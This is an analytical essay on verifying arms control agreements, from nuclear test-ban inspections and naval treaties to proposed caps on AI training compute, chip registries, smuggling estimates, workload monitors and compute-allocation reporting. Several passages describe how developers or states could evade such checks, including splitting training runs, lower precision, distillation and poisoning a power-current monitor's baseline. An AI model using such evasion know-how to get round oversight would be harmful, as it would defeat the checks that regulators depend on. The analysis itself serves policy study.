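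The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Seismic stations could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, based on sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The United States later lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

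Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither three nor seven was a technical result, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors in a year, as the original American figures imply, and 10 of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick n of the 100 at random, the chance that they visit at least one test is

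1 − C(90, n) ÷ C(100, n),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. Three inspections give a 27 per cent chance of catching the cheat, seven give 53 per cent and 20 give 90 per cent. Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious sites first. But the chance rises steadily with each inspection, and nothing in seismology determines where along the way a treaty becomes safe enough to sign.

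The negotiations were also messier than a dispute over error rates. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes disagreement inside the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed, and a misunderstanding in 1962 after the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets believed that Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) notes that American and Soviet experts at a technical conference in the late 1950s also disagreed, along national lines, about instruments, theories and data.

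In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where they did not need inspectors on each other's territory. They did not ban underground tests, which became routine. The treaty's compliance record therefore covers only the tests that were easiest to detect.

### When measurement reveals too much

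Khrushchev had a reason to refuse inspectors that was unrelated to hiding tests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the American ambassador in Moscow reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

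*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can use the information to win a war or an arms race.

In their model, a state considers arming in secret. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, which brings an advantage W. Success is immediately visible to everyone, and monitoring detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict, and so the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state can be trusted to comply if

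[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If S = 30, W = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.2, monitoring has to detect at least half of the unsuccessful attempts. If the state gets better at building the weapon and λ rises to 0.3, with nothing else changed, monitoring has to detect about 90 per cent.

There is also a maximum τ. Suppose that any access that raises τ above 0.7 would expose so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible in the first case, with τ between 0.5 and 0.7, but not in the second. Instruments accurate enough for the second case might well exist, but the inspected state could not safely allow their use.

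Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iran also cites its security when it refuses access.

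Negotiators can sometimes find a measurement that reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead relied partly on a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Another change was that the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

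Nuclear specialists tend to give more weight to this kind of political change. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon accept that the available technology has limited nuclear verification but argue that the main obstacles were political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same for AI. Their view rests on experience rather than a systematic comparison, but it fits the test ban talks well. The INF sensor suggests that technical and political obstacles are hard to separate, because a less revealing instrument is also easier to accept politically.

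### An attempt to score verification

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tested whether the most dangerous weapons have the strictest verification, as they would if danger alone determined how closely states check one another. During a two-day research event in April 2026, they scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, whether the agreement provides for states' own means of surveillance such as satellites, and how many phases of a weapon's life it covers. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most.

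Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. START I (58.69) and New START (56.84), which cut long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, followed by the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 Iran deal (48.82). But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another, scored 36.47, above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons. The Antarctic Treaty (17.35) and the Seabed Treaty (13.82), which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, were also near the bottom.

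Wan and colleagues attribute the outliers to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other and had similar reasons to do so. Agreements among many countries tend to have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, though users can change the weights in their online tool. The scores also measure what an agreement provides for, not whether anyone complied. The Iran deal ranked fourth, but the United States left it after three years. The Antarctic and Seabed treaties probably needed little verification, because few governments have wanted to put weapons in either place.

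Still, the scores fit the argument about depth. Downs and colleagues single out three arms agreements as deeper than the rest, and two of them, START I and the INF Treaty, are in the top three for verification. States seem to have insisted on strict measurement when they were giving up something they valued. But both treaties date from the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union's aims were changing, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the measurement helped prevent cheating.

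### Different numbers in the same treaty

The choice of metric affects which limits states will sign and which kinds of cheating remain easy. This is a narrower claim than the original argument, which claims too much. The best evidence comes from comparing several metrics under the same governments at the same time, because the politics are then much the same for all of them.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the number and the size of large warships. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to check how many a country had or how big their guns were. Spies could not detect a small excess in weight, however. The violations that Downs and colleagues list follow this pattern. Two American aircraft carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and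 an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. None of the violations at sea was an extra battleship. (The list also includes the Japanese battleship Yamato, at nearly twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.)

An extra battleship would also have been more provocative than a few thousand tons of hidden weight, so measurability may not explain the whole pattern. But the same governments failed to agree on any limits for aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. Checking either would have required intrusive inspections, which Britain refused because it feared revealing how few weapons it had in stock.

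Satellites later had a similar effect on missiles. American and Soviet talks on freezing their arsenals failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded in 1972 because each side could by then count the other's launchers from space. Relations between the two countries had also changed in those eight years. Being able to count launchers may have made the agreement possible, but the agreement was also easy to keep because its limits were undemanding.

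The German loan data isolate the effect of the metric better than any of these cases, because banks rated the same company in the same year under two sets of rules. No arms treaty allows such a clean comparison, partly because states do not let researchers see both the number they report and the number they believe is true.

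## Counting AI chips and training computation

Inspectors can count AI chips, as the naval powers counted battleships. Training compute has to be calculated, like the yield of an underground nuclear test. Most proposals for limiting AI by agreement cap training compute and use chip counts to check that nobody exceeds the cap.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Therefore

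training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend some of the time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

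Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, released in 2024, for both methods to be tried. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chip-hours imply 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 per cent more. The two estimates are close, but every input came from Meta. An outsider who knew only how many chips ran and for how long would have to guess the utilisation, and guessing 30 per cent instead of 40 would lower the result by a quarter.

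The first formula also needs a definition of "parameters". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller figure gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the larger gives 6 × 10²⁵. The smaller figure is right because parameters that aren't used for a token add no computation. An agreement would have to specify which parameters to count, and whether to include failed runs, experiments and the computation used to make training data.

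### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but it has no measuring instruments in data centres.

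California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. In both states, each company calculates for itself whether its model exceeds the threshold.

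In all three laws, training compute is therefore a figure the developer declares. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties but breaks no rule, so it gains little by hiding it, especially if it already tests its models and publishes reports. Even perfect compliance with these laws would be little evidence of how well the same number would resist gaming as a hard cap.

### Treaty proposals with a compute cap

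In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or other chips with the same total computing power, outside a monitored facility.

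At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored group of chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would have to link several groups to break the ban in a reasonable time.

The ban's limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and it would have prohibited even DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), two openly available models from 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and they thought setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

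An agreement to pause all training and allow only inference (running existing models) would be simpler than a cap on training computation. Lui (2026) compares the two in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Under a pause, inspectors would check that the chips run only permitted models. A cap would let some training continue, but inspectors would have to check how much computation each training run used, which Lui considers arguably harder. She warns against putting most of the research effort into verifying a pause.

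### Counting chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a registry could start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could begin now, without new technology, by visiting each declared site, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies in nuclear safeguards, so the counts should match the records exactly.

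However, chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents, much as the Montreal Protocol converts every gas into tonnes of CFC-11.

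A small hidden stock of chips could be enough to exceed a limit on training computation. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would therefore take about 8,000 of them, but reaching 10²⁴ would take only about 80. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that accounted for 99.9 per cent of them would miss about 22,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over four months.

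The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. With cooling, an H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, and satellite images can show the building, the cooling equipment and often the new power lines. But 8,000 chips draw about 11 megawatts, which is typical of many ordinary data centres, and 80 draw about as much as a large shop. Satellite images and grid data could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁶ operations or more, but would be of little use for a cap of 10²⁴.

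In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses to evaluate states, and discusses three in detail. She rates a shared database of public information, such as news reports and shipping records, as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reports by AI companies as medium. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre, the closest match to a chip registry, rate low because no international body has the power to demand them. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that the tools that are easiest to introduce depend on what companies choose to disclose, which is the kind of evidence that failed to expose Iraq's secret programme.

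An inspectorate would also need staff. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate might need engineers of that kind to judge what the chips are doing, though not to count them.

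### What smuggling shows about chip counts

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, a real test of how well anyone can track them. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

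In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire writes that Huang could not or would not say how many chips had gone missing. McGuire calls that number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the best public estimate, puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. If one owner could run all 660,000 together, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days.

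Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations say were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each sells, giving a median of 700,000. The overlap between the estimates is encouraging, but the first depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is 1.25 times what investigators have found if they detect 80 per cent of smuggling, and ten times if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI assumed they detect 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

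Two other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the ChinaTalk estimate and Epoch AI's grey-market model both draw on the first estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

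Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia could explain the gap, but so could differences in how customs services record goods in transit.

The largest discrepancy comes from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to news reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers with about 86,000. Comparing these two counts is the same method as the uranium balance, and it leaves about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. It does not show where they went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

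Megaspeed also shows how a party can reclassify itself. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to any company headquartered in China. Three weeks later, McGuire writes, a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Suppliers could then ship chips to it without a licence because it was a Singapore company on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

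Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work, because China never agreed to them. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so the police there have no reason to look for them. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to help enforce it. But a government that wanted to cheat would have far more resources for hiding chips than a smuggler has.

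### Checking where a chip is

Some proposed remedies would have chips report their location. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. For a chip in Beijing, almost 4,500 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least about 45 milliseconds. The reply can't arrive sooner than the distance allows, but congestion or a deliberate delay can slow it, so a slow reply is little evidence that a chip is far away.

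The weak point is how a chip proves its identity. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from the approved place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that combining this kind of system with physical inspections to follow up leads would be affordable and would make smuggling more costly. It adds that the system's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

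Congress is considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, which may become part of the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

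The bill would also accept other methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers working remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Renting chips this way was generally legal until a rule of 16 November 2026 barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. The rule also requires licences for chip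 exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

### Checking what a chip does

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out whether they are training a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could use these with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three rely on security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined state could probably circumvent all three until researchers solve a list of open problems.

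Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records everything its chips do and shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, a centre that runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm 880,000 of these, the other 20,000 could have supplied at most about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, which is below a cap of 10²⁴. Two such centres working together could exceed the cap, so inspectors would have to add up the unconfirmed chip-days across every site.

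To confirm the records, inspectors could repeat a random sample of the work on their own computers and compare results. If 5 per cent of the entries are false and they repeat k of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is about 95 per cent for 60 entries. In practice, chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept. They would also need a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak the models or the data, and no such centre exists.

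Sensors would reveal less. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably disguise training from anyone who saw only its power consumption. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment. Kimpson used a coil outside the wire to record the current drawn by a graphics processor (GPU) for 23.4 hours. He trained a statistical model only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time segments containing prohibited training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he alternated training with permitted work, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

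The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine the signals or ignore brief ones. A more serious problem is that the operator supplies the examples of permitted work. When Kimpson included training in those examples, the monitor could later raise no alarm during hidden training. Someone independent would therefore have to supervise the initial recording of the examples. The test also covered only five disguises, far fewer than a government could try.

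Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for a company to commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. However, a proof covers only the answers that come with it and cannot show that other chips were idle.

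Another idea is to restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not usefully join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the site but only minor changes to existing technology.

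People disagree about what this allows today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work inside data centres, question staff and examine hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean switching data centres off. The two views are compatible because inspectors can tell whether a data centre is running and learn a good deal from its staff, but cannot yet prove that a data centre running freely does only what the treaty allows.

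### How developers could stay under a limit

Some ways of getting around a compute cap would break the rules. A developer could split one training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention, or move part of it to a country outside the agreement. The total compute would stay the same, so the developer would have to hide that the parts belonged to one run. The same split could be legal if two companies each did part of the training and the rule counted only one company's share. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the compute a developer uses to modify an earlier model together with that of the original training run.

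Developers can also reduce the count openly. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. A cap on chip-hours would therefore allow about twice as much training, though a cap on total operations would be unaffected. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so if a developer managed to train with integers, those operations would still count under SB 53. To account for precision, American export rules weight each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

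Companies can adapt quickly to a technical limit, as Nvidia did under an earlier version of those rules. The 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate at which they exchange data. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as an H100 for AI training but exchanged data more slowly. This was legal until regulators dropped the data-exchange limit a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

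Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The AI Act's preamble says that the count of training computation should include computation used to generate training data. But producing an answer takes far less computation than training the model that gives it, so even a full count of the answers would leave out most of the computation behind the new model's ability. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

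The last option is to move computation from training to use. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. Two copies of the same model, with identical training compute, can therefore perform very differently depending on how much computation their owners use on each problem.

As with the banks' 364-day promises to lend, the parties could stop these legal methods only by changing the definition.

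### How the compute needed for a capability falls

Even if nobody tried to get round a limit, its meaning would change, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every h months, then

compute needed after t months = starting compute × 2^(−t ÷ h).

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a range from 5 to 14. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, or with 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the slow end of the range and 7 × 10²³ at the fast end. In the treaty proposal, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the cap after two halvings, or 16 months. Scher and colleagues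 acknowledge this, so their draft also restricts research into better algorithms. No one has a numerical measure of such research, and inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers.

Estimates of the rate differ widely. In a rough analysis in December 2025, Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, argued that the compute needed to match an existing model might be falling by a factor of as much as 60 a year. Halving every 8 months implies a factor of 2.8. Distillation probably accounts for part of such a fast rate, since developers who are catching up can train their models on the outputs of more advanced ones.

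Small developers may benefit less from new algorithms than Ho's average suggests, according to a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but the main innovations that Gundlach's team tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. If so, a cap on compute would remain meaningful for longer for developers kept below it. The experiments did not cover distillation or reasoning at length, which may matter more now.

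Compute is a loose guide to ability. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used less than a tenth of the training compute of the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, yet DeepSeek reported better results on most of the tests it compared. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training.

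Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is still the best first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when no test of the model is possible, and a compute threshold exempts almost everyone who isn't training a very large model. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour per chip, the 29-day run of 100,000 chips would cost about 140 million dollars, which is beyond nearly all universities and small companies. In their scheme, a model that crosses the threshold is examined more closely, and the results determine what its developer must do. A filter can tolerate some drift, because a harmless model above the threshold only undergoes some unnecessary testing, and regulators can extend the rules to dangerous models below it, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do.

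Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that fixed thresholds would fail because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Baker and colleagues write that even if inspectors could prove that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, governments would still need a separate analysis to know whether that made it safe.

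The parties could lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, but each reduction would make compliance harder to verify. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP after five years to block the same capability. A cheater training for a year would need about 8,000 hidden H100s to exceed the first limit and about 44 to exceed the second.

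## Reporting what AI companies use their computing power for

A cap on training compute applies to individual training runs, but Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development (R&D). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that if a rule only delays training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime. Progress could then jump when the runs resume, or a rival could steal the unused ideas.

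In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide all their computing power among capability research, safety research, serving customers and idle capacity. Independent auditors would check the reports. An agreement could then cap the share that goes to capability research. The metric would be the reported share, and the regulated quantity would be the computing power actually used to make models more capable. The outcome to prevent is AI advancing faster than people can make it safe.

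### The debate about pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI, which means controlling how fast it advances. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed ways to start by pacing American companies. They think the same measures, with some changes, are promising for an international agreement.

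In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

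*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping capability research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which favours the cap, and are very uncertain.

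A waiting period would also require checking how companies use their chips. Auditors would have to know which jobs help improve future models and which models are doing that work. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing plan short of switching the chips off has this requirement, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### How a company would calculate its shares

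The website *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the method. A company first logs every job run on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For each research job, it also records the code, the data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started.

The company then converts all its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* does this by comparing peak speeds, so it counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s. Suppose a company uses 200,000 H100s for capability research and 100,000 TPUv7s for customers. Research takes 67 per cent of the chips but 47 per cent of the H100-equivalents. A ratio based on memory instead of speed would give another share, so it helps that Dean and Larsen want companies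 to publish their ratios.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Capability research includes experiments with algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with either. The category covers work with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Customers' conversations also count if the company later trains on them. Research with minimal effect on capabilities, including much safety research, goes into a separate category, as do programs that watch for misuse.

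The company also estimates its idle capacity (spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use). It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company did not classify as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

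Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor checks whether the computing power they can see is split as the company claims, and whether the company is using any they can't see.

Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be caught lying.

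### Cutting capability research from 66 to 20 per cent

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an invented company:

| Use of computing power | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer use | 19 | 51 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

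The first two rows together make up the capability share, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. A company with a million H100-equivalents would move 460,000 of them out of capability work, with 320,000 going to customers and 70,000 each to monitoring and other research. The company doesn't have to switch off any chips and can sell most of the computing power it frees up, which should make the cap easier to accept than a pause.

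However, the cap limits the share of computing power used for capability work, not the amount. If the company's total grew to 3.3 million H100-equivalents, the 20 per cent cap would allow it 660,000 for capability work, as much as it used before the cap.

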